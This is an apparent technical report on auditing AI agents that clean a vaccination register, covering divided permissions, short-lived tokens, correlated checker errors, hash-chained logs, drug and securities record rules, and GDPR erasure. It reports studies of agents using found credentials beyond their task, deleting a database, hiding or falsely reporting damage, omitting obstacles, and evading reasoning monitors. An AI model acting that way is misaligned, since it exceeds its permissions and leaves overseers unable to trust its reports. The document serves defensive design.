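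An agent also shouldn't write the only account of its own work. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials where agents did damage, the agent left no usable report of it, mostly because it ran out of turns first. Agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they did write. These were small models, but any agent that crashes halfway through a task will also fail to report.

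No agent should have the power to create accounts or change permissions, because it could use that power to give itself all the others. One program could safely handle both intake and backup, provided it can add copies but not overwrite or delete them.

Separate accounts achieve little if one agent can give orders to another. If the transformation agent can ask a deletion agent to "clean up old copies" and the deletion agent complies, the transformation agent can in practice both change and delete records. So can anyone who is able to insert an instruction into its data. The deletion program should therefore accept only a list that two people have approved.

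### Credentials that expire

Each identity needs its own credential, or the division has no effect in practice. According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), users across industries share their passwords and keys with agents, which makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the user's in every log. If the nightly agent logged in as M. Holm, the event entry for the date conversion would attribute it to her.

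Many credentials are also "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August post, warns that people leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents may find forgotten ones and use them to gain more access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did this. The post recommends short-lived credentials limited to a particular task and service, and says that existing standards support them.

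For the register, a small program could issue the agent a token at 23:00 that allows it to read that night's files and write to that night's branch. The token would expire at 23:45, so anyone who later found a copy in a log couldn't use it. The program could also tie the token to a secret key on the agent's machine, so that a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it on another machine.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes binding an agent's identity to the signature of its current code and model, and rechecking it at every critical operation. A changed agent would then lose its access until someone approved it. This is easier when the model runs on the register's own computers, because if an outside company hosts it, the register has to trust that company to report which version is running.

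Limiting what a token can do protects against an agent's mistakes better than limiting how long it lasts. Deleting the PocketOS volume took one request, so an account-wide token that expired after five minutes would still have allowed it. Expiry mainly limits the harm from leaked or forgotten tokens.

Some agents that come across a credential use it outside their task. In the database experiment, Qwen3.5-9B used the planted administrator's password in 29% of the trials in which it saw the password, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 12%.

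### Are two agents two parties?

The main objection to dividing work among agents is that separation of duties assumes the parties will not all fail in the same way. Two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating, whereas two clerks who want to steal have to find each other and agree to do it.

Even people who work independently can make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Over a million test cases, every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates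 would predict if the failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same places. A second program can still be useful, but nobody can calculate its value by multiplying the two failure rates.

Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

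| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but if the link between accuracy and agreement has held, today's stronger models make fewer errors and share a larger proportion of the errors they do make.

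The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of one model's errors that another would miss. It does apply to a common design in which two agents do the same work and a program compares their results. When both agents are wrong, the program detects the error only if their answers differ. This check is even weaker for the clinics' dates, which have only two likely readings, day first or month first. Two agents that both misread 03/04/2026 will almost certainly agree on the same wrong date.

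Having a model check its own work is worse than having it check another model's. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh sessions and without knowing which model had given each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. Opening a new session therefore doesn't make a model an independent check on its own work.

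### Why more votes may not help

An organization might hope to fix this by asking several times. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined sets of eight answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave to the same question, and measured how far a checker's mistakes in marking them went together. The correlation ρ was 0.53. For k answers, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is:

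n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With k = 8, n is 1.7. However many answers there are, n never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 1.9. The correlation was close to zero where the checker only had to tidy up formatting, and between 0.38 and 0.69 where it had to interpret things such as fractions or intervals. Likewise, if a checker misunderstands the date format in a clinic's file, it will misjudge the whole batch, so 800 checked entries don't amount to 800 separate checks.

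Voting has the same limit. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated checkers with the same individual error rate but varied how their errors were related. The score averages accuracy on correct items and accuracy on faulty ones. A single checker scored 66.1%. A majority vote of five scored 77.1% when their errors were independent, 71.2% when they shared a cause in the prompt, and 64.9%, slightly worse than a single checker, when most of their errors were aligned. Because the data are artificial, the figures show how the effect works but not how large it is in practice.

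### What models, code and people each add

For one kind of filter, NIST's catalogue defines independence as a different code base and different supporting libraries. Using language models from two companies may add little independence, since in Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a company accounted for only 2 to 7 percentage points of the agreement on wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* indicates that a different model is still a better checker than the same one. In the register, it could compare both patients' original entries before a merge and flag doubtful cases for the engineer, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard against a wrong merge reaching the live data.

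Fixed code adds a different kind of protection because it doesn't follow instructions in a comment field and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It can still contain its author's misunderstanding, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, and it can hinder legitimate work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate of this sort. A person writes down beforehand how each action can be undone and how completely. Before the agent changes anything, the gate looks for a series of steps that would reverse the change. It scores the series from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the change if the score is below 0.80.

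Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on three kinds of simulated customer service. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. On retail tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the gate's benefit. A nightly job has fewer kinds of action than a customer service desk, so its rules are easier to write. A mistaken refusal in the register usually means waiting until the engineer arrives in the morning.

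People can find out things that are not in the data. M. Holm, for example, can phone a clinic and ask whether it writes the day first in dates. She can also be held responsible for her decision, which no program can. People who see too many requests stop reading them, so it makes sense to save human approval for merges, new program versions, permission changes and deletions.

Two people approving a deletion provide only one check if both rely on the agent's one-line summary, because an error in the summary will mislead them both. One of them should open the list of records to be deleted and look up a few, while the other compares the list with the retention schedule.

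## What must the audit trail contain, and what does the law require of it?

An agent that writes the log can mislead both the people who approve a deletion and anyone who investigates it later. An audit trail, the time-ordered account of each action on a record and who or what took it, should therefore come mostly from software the agent doesn't control.

### What agents report after doing harm

In 68% of the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 21%, it recognized the harm and apologized. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, such as claiming to have fixed every bug, making up test results or inventing steps to recover the files. Most of the agents that stayed silent probably didn't know they had done any harm, because a command's output seldom lists the files it changed. One agent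 reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, the agents left no usable report in at least a fifth of the damaging trials, mostly because they had used up their 15 turns. A higher turn limit would probably help. The automatic scorer also accepted some misleading reports, so the true share of bad reports was higher than measured.

These were small models, but stronger ones don't reliably report better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's tests found both models similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. In the vaccination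 register, an agent that left a missing clinic file out of its report would make the night look normal, but a log kept by the intake program would show 49 files instead of 50.

An agent's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence. Mowshowitz relays another OpenAI finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The reasoning is still worth keeping because it may show an investigator where a misreading began, but it can't prove why the agent acted.

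### Linking each entry to the one before

A log is tamper-evident if any later change to it is detectable. The usual method goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), which shows how to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that stamped it. In their scheme, each certificate contains a hash of information from the previous one, so the service can't insert a backdated certificate later without breaking the sequence.

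A log can use the same idea. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its link is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. A toy version multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the entries are the numbers of merges on four nights, and someone later changes the second from 38 to 37 to hide a merge:

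| Night | Merges logged | Link | Merges after tampering | Link after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 38 | 18 | 37 | 17 |
| 3 | 41 | 67 | 41 | 60 |
| 4 | 44 | 13 | 44 | 64 |

If the forger changes only the entry, the entry no longer matches its link. To hide this, the forger has to recompute that link and every one after it, which changes the last link from 13 to 64. Finding other numbers that lead to 13 is easy in the toy version, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

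### Proving one entry among a million

Checking an old entry against the last link means recomputing every link in between. In a log of a million entries, this could take a million steps, and the checker would need to see all the later entries.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, avoids this with a Merkle tree. A program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Eight entries produce eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

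An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 3 of 8, a clinic needs the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. From these and its own copy of entry 3, it can compute the root. If the result matches the published root, the log contains an entry identical to the clinic's copy.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million entries need 20 levels, and a proof needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The clinic can therefore confirm that the log includes its file without seeing anything about other clinics' patients.

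A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Hashing yesterday's root together with the combined hash of entries 5 to 8 should give today's root, but it won't if someone has altered or removed one of the first four entries. For a million entries, this proof is about as short as an inclusion proof.

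### Who holds the root

This protection fails if the forger can also replace the root. In the toy example, the altered chain is consistent and ends in 64, so only someone who wrote down 13 beforehand can tell it was altered. Surety, a company that grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work, dealt with this by printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week, because nobody could alter every copy of the newspaper.

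The register could send its root to a regional health office every ten minutes, which takes 144 messages and less than 5 kilobytes a day. The office would accept a new root only with a consistency proof, and no account on the register's side, including the agent's, could change the roots the office had already stored. An intruder could still alter entries made since the last message, so a shorter interval would expose fewer entries.

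Whoever runs the log could also keep two versions and send a different root to each outside party. Each version would pass every test on its own, but the health office and the clinics will find the difference if they occasionally compare the roots they have received.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can reveal an event that never entered the log. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, but Kaya and colleagues switched it off while loading their data and purged it before each trial so that it couldn't be used for recovery. An agent with a sufficiently powerful account could easily do the same to hide a change or, more plausibly, to free disk space.

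Certificate Transparency discourages people from leaving certificates out of its logs, rather than trying to detect omissions afterwards. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a new website certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. Someone can still create a certificate without logging it, but most visitors' browsers will reject it.

The register could apply the same rule to its own changes. The publication program would refuse to merge a night's branch until it received an inclusion proof for the corresponding log entry. This wouldn't stop an administrator who edits the live tables directly, so the daily search for changes without entries is still necessary. The logging software should also write a short entry every few minutes when nothing is happening. Otherwise, nobody can tell a quiet hour from one when the log was off.

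### What goes into the log

No single component records everything an investigator needs. The database can record which rows changed but not what instruction led to the change. The software that runs the agent has the instruction but may not have a record of what a command did.

| Source | What it can supply | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Database and storage | Time, account and command; old and new values of each changed row; refused commands; changes to permissions, backups and the logging itself | Who instructed the agent, or which model was running |
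| Software that runs the agent | Full instruction and its author; model version and settings; text the agent read; tool calls and their results; approvals | What a command really did to the data |
| The model | Its interpretation of the task and its stated reason | Whether that account is accurate |

The old and new values matter most for repair. A command to delete every duplicate doesn't list the rows it deleted, so a log of commands alone isn't enough to separate two patients' records after a wrong merge. The log entry needs both original records, or a reference to stored versions that the agent can't change.

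Refused commands are worth keeping in the audit trail because they may be the only sign of an agent trying to get more access. When agents in the database experiment guessed at administrator accounts, every guess failed, so the data looked the same as before.

The software that runs the agent should also log when it shortens a long session, because this can remove instructions from the model's context. Without that entry, an investigator who found "never merge patients from different clinics" in the original prompt would conclude that the model had ignored it. Someone might then replace the model, although the fault was in the software that removed the instruction.

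The sources also need a common identifier for each run. If the register issues a new token every night, the database can record the token used for each change, and the issuing program can record which run received that token. This is more reliable than asking the agent to label its own commands. The model's stated reason can then appear beside the change, in a field labeled as the model's statement.

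### Drug records in the United States and Europe

Drug regulation has some of the oldest rules on electronic audit trails. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 has applied since 1997 to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as a vaccine maker's batch records. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trails that "independently" record when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing this clause, but the rules for each type of record still apply.

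The word "independently" presumably excludes a trail that an agent writes about its own work. It is less clear whether an agent counts as an operator, since the rule's drafters almost certainly weren't considering language models. Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual. If M. Holm, the register manager, worked for a vaccine maker, the agent could prepare a batch record for her but couldn't sign it in her name.

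The European Union's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The 2011 version tells companies to consider, based on a risk assessment, a system-generated record of all relevant changes and deletions. They must document the reason for each change or deletion and review the trail regularly. The requirement for a reason is awkward when an agent makes the change. A company can log the model's explanation, but it would be safer to record the approved instruction or rule that authorized the change and keep the explanation as additional information.

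The 2011 version of Annex 11 is under revision. In July 2025, regulators published drafts of a new Annex 11, a new chapter on documentation and an entirely new Annex 22 on AI, and planned to issue final versions from 2026, according to *Annex 11 Draft*. According to GMP Publishing's summary, the draft of Annex 11 strengthens the requirements for audit trails, data integrity and oversight of suppliers. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* has closed. In April 2026 the 2011 version was still in force, and *GMP Annex 22 readiness* (2026) expected the final Annex 22 in the second half of the year.

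The draft of Annex 22 covers deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and excludes generative AI and large language models, according to PQE Group's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. If the final version keeps this scope, it won't set out rules for agents. But the draft does say that the excluded models should not be used in critical applications. It allows them where they have no direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, if a qualified person takes responsibility for the output.

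An agent that edits batch records affects data integrity directly, so the draft would rule it out. A company could presumably still have an agent write a conversion program, then validate and approve that program like any other software. The program would fall under Annex 11, and the agent would never touch the records.

### Broker-dealer records in the United States

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep ledgers and similar records for six years and many other records, including business communications, for three. From 1997, firms that stored these records electronically had to use media that nobody could rewrite or erase.

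Since an amendment took effect in January 2023, firms can either still use such media or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail for as long as the rule requires them to keep the record. The trail must contain every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, "if applicable", the identity of the individual who performed it, and anything else needed to re-create the original record after a change or deletion.

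An auditor can test this by picking a record that an agent has altered and asking for the first version. A trail that records old and new values passes, but a list of commands or a model's summary of its work does not. The phrase "if applicable" seems to allow for automated changes that involve no individual, but a firm that relies on it for an agent's changes won't be able to say who authorized them.

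Neither the rule nor the drug regulations require a hash chain or a Merkle tree, but either method could help a firm show that its trail is complete. Without one, an examiner has to trust the administrators who were able to edit the trail.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules focus mainly on how an AI system behaves rather than what happens to a particular record. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its daily operation. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

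These duties may not apply to many data pipelines. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess whether people are eligible for public healthcare services, but a listed system is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. The preamble's examples of such tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicates among applications. The register's agent does much the same work. If it also began to decide who could receive a publicly funded vaccine, the exemption would probably no longer apply.

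Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets a weak standard for record integrity. It doesn't require the old and new values of each record, or a log that reveals tampering. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for wrong merges, which can go unnoticed for a year.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since the original date has passed, an organization should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on the later dates.

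### When a patient asks for erasure

Permanent logs and immutable copies conflict with Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions include legal duties to keep data and reasons of public interest in public health. A broker-dealer can usually refuse to erase a trade record that EU or member-state law requires it to keep, but a US rule such as 17a-4 may not be enough. A vaccination register could probably refuse to erase the record of a dose, but not necessarily a phone number that a patient gave for optional reminders.

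If the patient is entitled to erasure, deleting the number from the live table may not remove every copy. The number may also be in the clinic's original file, the backups, and the old and new values in the log. An agent that keeps memory between runs may hold another copy. *Always-On Agents* lists extending a deletion to everything derived from the data as one of five properties such systems should preserve, and warns that nothing now prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy.

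The simplest remedy is to keep personal data out of the permanent part of the log. The log can hold a hash of each entry, while the entry is kept in ordinary storage where an authorized person can delete it. Deleting an entry leaves the chain or tree intact because it is built from the hashes alone. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board similarly advised against putting personal data on a chain where this would conflict with data protection principles.

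Someone could still work out an entry's contents from an ordinary hash by hashing guesses until one matches. An entry containing only a birth date from the past hundred years and a dose date from the past year has about 13 million combinations, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. The program should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and store that number with the entry. Once the entry and its number are deleted, nobody can use the remaining hash to check a guess.

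The same method works for the clinics' files. If the register has only one checksum for a whole file, then after one patient's line is deleted, the checksum can no longer verify the remaining lines. If the register instead builds a Merkle tree from the file's lines, with a random number for each, it can delete one line, keep that line's hash and still prove that the others are unchanged.

For backups, an organization can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes the data unreadable in every immutable copy at once. A million 32-byte keys take only 32 megabytes, but they have to be stored apart from the long-lived backups, or a destroyed key could be recovered from an old backup. Destroying a key should require the same two approvals as deleting a record. The GDPR doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, and the encrypted data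 would become readable again if someone broke the encryption.

Another common solution is to let the backups expire. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until it is overwritten, provided that the organization puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. For the register, this means keeping a list of erased entries by permanent number and erasing them again after every restore, before anyone can use the restored data. If the oldest monthly backup is a year old, a patient's phone number could survive in the backups for about a year. A shorter schedule would remove it sooner but leave less time to discover a silent error while a clean copy still exists.

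## What would an audit design for the whole pipeline look like?

Before the managers of the vaccination register can combine these protections, they have to decide whether each night the agent edits the records itself or writes a program that a fixed system runs after a person reviews it.

### Editing records or writing code

*SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same tasks. Six models converted data between systems with different formats, in ten scenarios with three runs each. The results matched the reference exactly 77% of the time when the models rewrote the data themselves and 83% of the time when they wrote a conversion program. The gap was much wider for dates (56% against 95%), which the researchers attribute partly to testing each program on sample data before using it. Those dates were in an unambiguous international format, so the result doesn't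 show that a program would correctly interpret ambiguous dates from a clinic that writes the day first. The programs did slightly worse on sensor readings, at 50% against 56%, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with so few runs.

Code is also far cheaper for large batches. In *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a cleaning program from 110 to 369 rows that people had corrected by hand, which took one to two hours per dataset. The program then ran without a model. For a tax table of 200,000 rows, writing and running the program took 4.42 minutes and $0.08 in model fees, while a single pass by a system that consulted a model throughout cost $93.49. Across six datasets, the programs almost never changed a correct value. They left 32% of the errors unrepaired in a table of flights and 23% in a hospital table, counting wrong values that a program replaced with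 other wrong values.

A program repeats its mistakes on every row that matches its rules. One rule for the tax table stripped leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 became 627. The benchmark's answer key counted this as a correction, but in a real US address the zeros are part of the code. A reviewer could spot that rule in a few lines of code before it ran, which is much easier than finding its effects in 200,000 edited rows.

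Some tasks are hard to turn into code. Laban and colleagues excluded from DELEGATE-52 any task that a short program could complete, so every edit required some understanding of the text. This helps explain why their agents mostly wrote files out directly instead of using code. The register has such tasks too. For example, someone has to decide whether Anna Berg and Anna Berg-Lund, who share a birthday but not an address, are the same person, and a clinic's comment may be the only clue.

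The agent can do both kinds of work without permission to edit any records. For conversions, it writes a program. For merges, it lists proposed pairs with its reasons, and a fixed program merges the pairs the engineer approves. The programs still need review. In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), most code from five models reproduced a verified result with more than 99% accuracy, but only after some manual correction. An error rate of 1% would put 100 wrong entries into the register every night.

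### One night's run

This is how the night of 3 April would go, using the separate accounts that divide the register's work:

| Step | Who acts | Evidence left | Check that must pass | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00, receipt | Intake program | The clinics' files, checksums and arrival times | Each file matches the checksum and entry count its clinic sent | Intake program, for that clinic's file only |
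| 23:10, conversion | Fixed program, in the version M. Holm approved | Event entry with version, counts and checksums | Control totals, the seven-day rule and the planted entries | Audit program |
| 23:20, merge proposals | Agent | The pairs and reasons; the prompt, model version and rows read | No more than 100 proposals, and none that joins the planted patients | Audit program |
| 23:40, first publication | Publication program | Log entry, with proof that the log contains it | The branch contains the expected changes and no others | Publication program, or the engineer on call |
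| 00:30, backup | Backup program | New locked copy, with its count and checksum | The copy opens on another machine and holds 1,010,000 entries | The storage service, which refuses to overwrite a locked copy |
| 08:00, merges | Engineer, then publication program | Her decision on each pair | Only the approved pairs have changed | Engineer |

New entries go live at 23:40 without human review, while merges wait for the engineer. This departs from the Bauplan procedure, in which the engineer approves the whole branch, but Friday night's doses don't wait until Monday. Unmerged duplicates do little harm while the clinics are closed. The program that texts patients runs last, after the engineer has finished.

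The check at 23:40 follows *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which describes a system that compares a task's changes with the authorized ones just before the task's changes take effect. The system locks the tables so that nothing can change during the comparison, and it stops if it finds an extra change, a missing one or a different result. In the register, the expected changes are 10,000 new rows and no alterations to old ones. If one old row differs, the publication program stops. The comparison doesn't assess whether an authorized change was a good idea.

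Another check uses information from outside the pipeline. Every working day, the audit program picks ten new entries at random and returns each to the clinic that sent it, with the date and vaccine written out in words. Clinic staff compare the entry with their own notes, and the reviewer from outside the register's team reads their replies.

In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) gives a good reason for placing checks where a result goes out, where an action becomes irreversible, and where the system stores something for later use. An agent may try many things that come to nothing, so examining all of them is wasteful.

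### Has anyone tested such a combination?

This design is a proposal. Evidence supports many of its parts, but no published study appears to have tested such a combination from receipt to restore. Agarwal and colleagues call end-to-end evaluation of autonomous data systems an open challenge. Eshun and colleagues describe their own architecture, which has approval gates and limits on automated actions, as "prescriptive rather than empirical". Tagliabue and colleagues provide a working implementation of the branch procedure but no measurements. Zhang proposes eight layers of protection and says nobody knows whether such layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

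The closest evidence comes from Kaya and colleagues, who ran scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB. Without protections, 53 combinations of mistake and database caused permanent loss. Least privilege prevented 29 of them, the stronger command filter prevented 38, and the two together prevented 41. Adding least privilege to the filter prevented only three more because both work by refusing commands and they let many of the same ones through. Restoring a fresh backup undid all 53 losses. This suggests combining protections that work in different ways, although the test was mild for both the filter and the backups.

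### Five failures replayed

The agent can't drop the live table because its account has no access to it, but an engineer still could. Suppose she drops the table of doses at 14:00 on 4 April, thinking it is a test copy. Queries fail at once and clinics call within minutes. She restores the backup from 00:30, which includes the previous night's entries, and reapplies the morning's merges and corrections from the log. If the log is complete, no records are lost. Doctors lose access for as long as the restore takes, which managers know from the monthly drill.

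For the date error, suppose M. Holm has approved a conversion program that reads the month first. On 3 April its control total doesn't match the clinics', so the audit program stops the run before any doctor sees a wrong date. The engineer corrects the program in the morning and reruns it on the original files, and the entries arrive about half a day late. If the faulty program had gone into use on 13 April, its fallback would have read every date correctly until the end of the month. The same check would have stopped it on 1 May, when it first misread dates.

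Wrong merges are harder to stop. Suppose the agent gets a new model that treats a shared name and birthday as proof of identity, and ten of the 50 merges it proposes are wrong. That affects 0.1% of the night's new entries. If the agent also proposes merging the two planted patients, the audit program rejects the list at 23:20. If it doesn't, the engineer is the main defence. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a statement of the consequences still approved 24% of unsafe requests. At that rate, she would approve two or three of the ten wrong merges and reject the rest, and that many rejections should lead her to hold back the whole list. If the agent proposed merging 1,000 old entries, or 0.1% of the register, the limit of 100 proposals would stop it.

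If a wrong merge goes unnoticed for a year, separating the two entries still takes only minutes, but nobody can give the patient a missed dose on time. Someone also has to correct whatever the register produced from the merged entry, such as the list of patients due for a dose. Zhang suggests recording which data each saved result depends on and marking the result "possibly stale" when any of that data changes. This will flag some results that are still right, but it should never present an outdated one as current.

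A faulty backup job might try to save every night's copy under the same name. The storage service blocks it from overwriting the locked copy, and an alert tells the managers that night that no new backup has arrived. They lose one night's backup, but the live register and the older copies are unharmed. A job that wrote new copies that looked complete but were unusable would be worse, because the good ones would gradually expire. The 00:30 check should catch most unusable copies, and the monthly drill should catch the rest while good monthly copies remain.

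The fifth failure is a checker that shares the converter's mistake. If both programs read the month first, the clinics' control totals still expose the error, because neither program produced them. But suppose both use an outdated list of vaccine codes, so that 5% of new entries name the wrong vaccine. The dates and counts are correct, and the planted entries pass too if their author used the same list. Only the clinics' replies can reveal the fault. If ten entries are checked with the clinics each day, there is a 95% chance of finding a wrong one within six working days, by which time the register would hold about 4,000 wrong entries. The engineer can convert them again from the originals, but can't undo decisions that doctors have already made from them.

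### The auditor's schedule

Companies typically audit their data once or twice a year, according to Agarwal and colleagues. On that schedule, the outdated vaccine list could stay in use for months. The register's auditor would work to a tighter one:

| How often | Task | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten minutes, automatically | The health office checks that the new log still contains the old one | Any failed or missing message |
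| Every night, automatically | Check the planted entries, and compare yesterday's register with today's | Wrong results, and changes with no log entry |
| Every working day | Return ten entries to the clinics | Replies and disagreements |
| Every week | The health offices compare their copies of the original files and the log values they have received | Any mismatch |
| Every month | Restore drill | Time taken and differences found |
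| Every month | Plant errors to test the checks | Detection rate for each kind of error |
| Every month | Try forbidden actions from each account, on test data | Any that succeed |
| Every quarter | Review with M. Holm who holds which permission, and rehearse losing a whole server | Permissions removed and time to recover |

Besides the planted entries, which test the pipeline, the auditor plants errors to test the checks. Each month the auditor copies one night's branch, makes 60 wrong changes to the copy, and counts how many the checks find. The changes include 15 each of wrong values, wrong merges, dropped rows and double counts. If the checks find all 60, the true miss rate for such errors is probably below 5%. Finding all 15 of one kind only shows that the miss rate for that kind is probably below 18%. After a year of perfect results, with all 180 errors of each kind found, the rate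 for each kind is probably below 2%.

The audit should also test the engineer's attention. The audit program can add two wrong merges to her list each night, and the publication program discards them whatever she decides. If she starts approving them, someone else should take over the reviews for a while.

A detection rate applies only to errors like the ones the auditor planted. Kaya and colleagues tested their scoring program by damaging each database on purpose and confirming that the program detected it. In the experiment itself, a broader count later found 698 trials in which agents had damaged the live data. Every protected row was intact in 86 of these, so checking those rows alone would have missed the damage.

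The rate also depends on who decides what counts as correct. Zhang cites a system for answering database questions with a stated error risk of 10%. When experts judged the answers, the risk was 17% to 20%. Someone other than the author of the checks should therefore choose the planted errors.

### What it costs

At the end of the first year, storage costs a few dollars a month at common cloud prices. The register grows by 3.65 million entries a year, so each nightly backup takes up about 4.6 gigabytes by then, and the 42 backups together need roughly 170 gigabytes. The log, an offline copy and four sets of the clinics' files bring the total to about 200 gigabytes.

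Staff time costs much more:

| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,200 merges and 60 planted ones | 11.5 |
| Alerts and replies from clinics | 5 |
| Restore drill | 4 |
| Planting errors and scoring the checks | 3 |
| Testing and reviewing permissions | 2 |
| Reviewing new versions of programs | 2 |
| Two people approving deletions | 1 |
| Total | 28.5 |

That is a little under a fifth of a full-time job. Only the first figure is based on a measurement, the median of 33 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' study, and difficult merges will take longer. The other figures are rough guesses that the managers should replace with their own after a month or two. Clinic staff also spend about seven hours a month on the returned entries, or about eight minutes per clinic.

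Building the system costs more than running it. Eshun and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers could set up their architecture in stages, and that model fees would come to tens or hundreds of dollars a month. They describe their cost figures as indicative rather than measured.

### A version for a small organization

A charity with 5,000 members and one part-time administrator can't divide the work among six accounts. It can still get much of the protection from five habits:

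1. Keep a daily backup with another provider, locked for at least 60 days, under a password that the agent can't reach.
2. Save every incoming file unchanged in a folder that the agent can read but not alter.
3. Let the agent work on a copy of the membership list, and look at the rows that differ before replacing the real one.
4. Give the agent its own account, and keep administrators' passwords out of any file it can open.
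5. Restore a backup once a month and compare it with the live list.

The backup should come first, because it undid every scripted loss in the database experiment. Kaya and colleagues also advise comparing the data before and after a run instead of relying on the agent's report. With 50 changes a day, the comparison takes the administrator about half an hour at the speed measured in the approval study, and less if most changes are simple. Eshun and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest useful system and adding automated repairs only after that system has proved useful.

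This version isn't independent, because the administrator who approves the changes can also alter the list, and nobody could prove that she hadn't tampered with it. Having a treasurer or board member hold the password to the backup account would provide some protection. The administrator will also miss wrong changes that look reasonable, though she can repair them later from the saved files.

### Is it too slow to be worth automating?

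The programs run in minutes. Human review takes longest and covers 40 merges out of 10,000 entries. Converting the dates by hand, at ten seconds each, would take 28 hours a night, so the register saves far more time than the reviews take.

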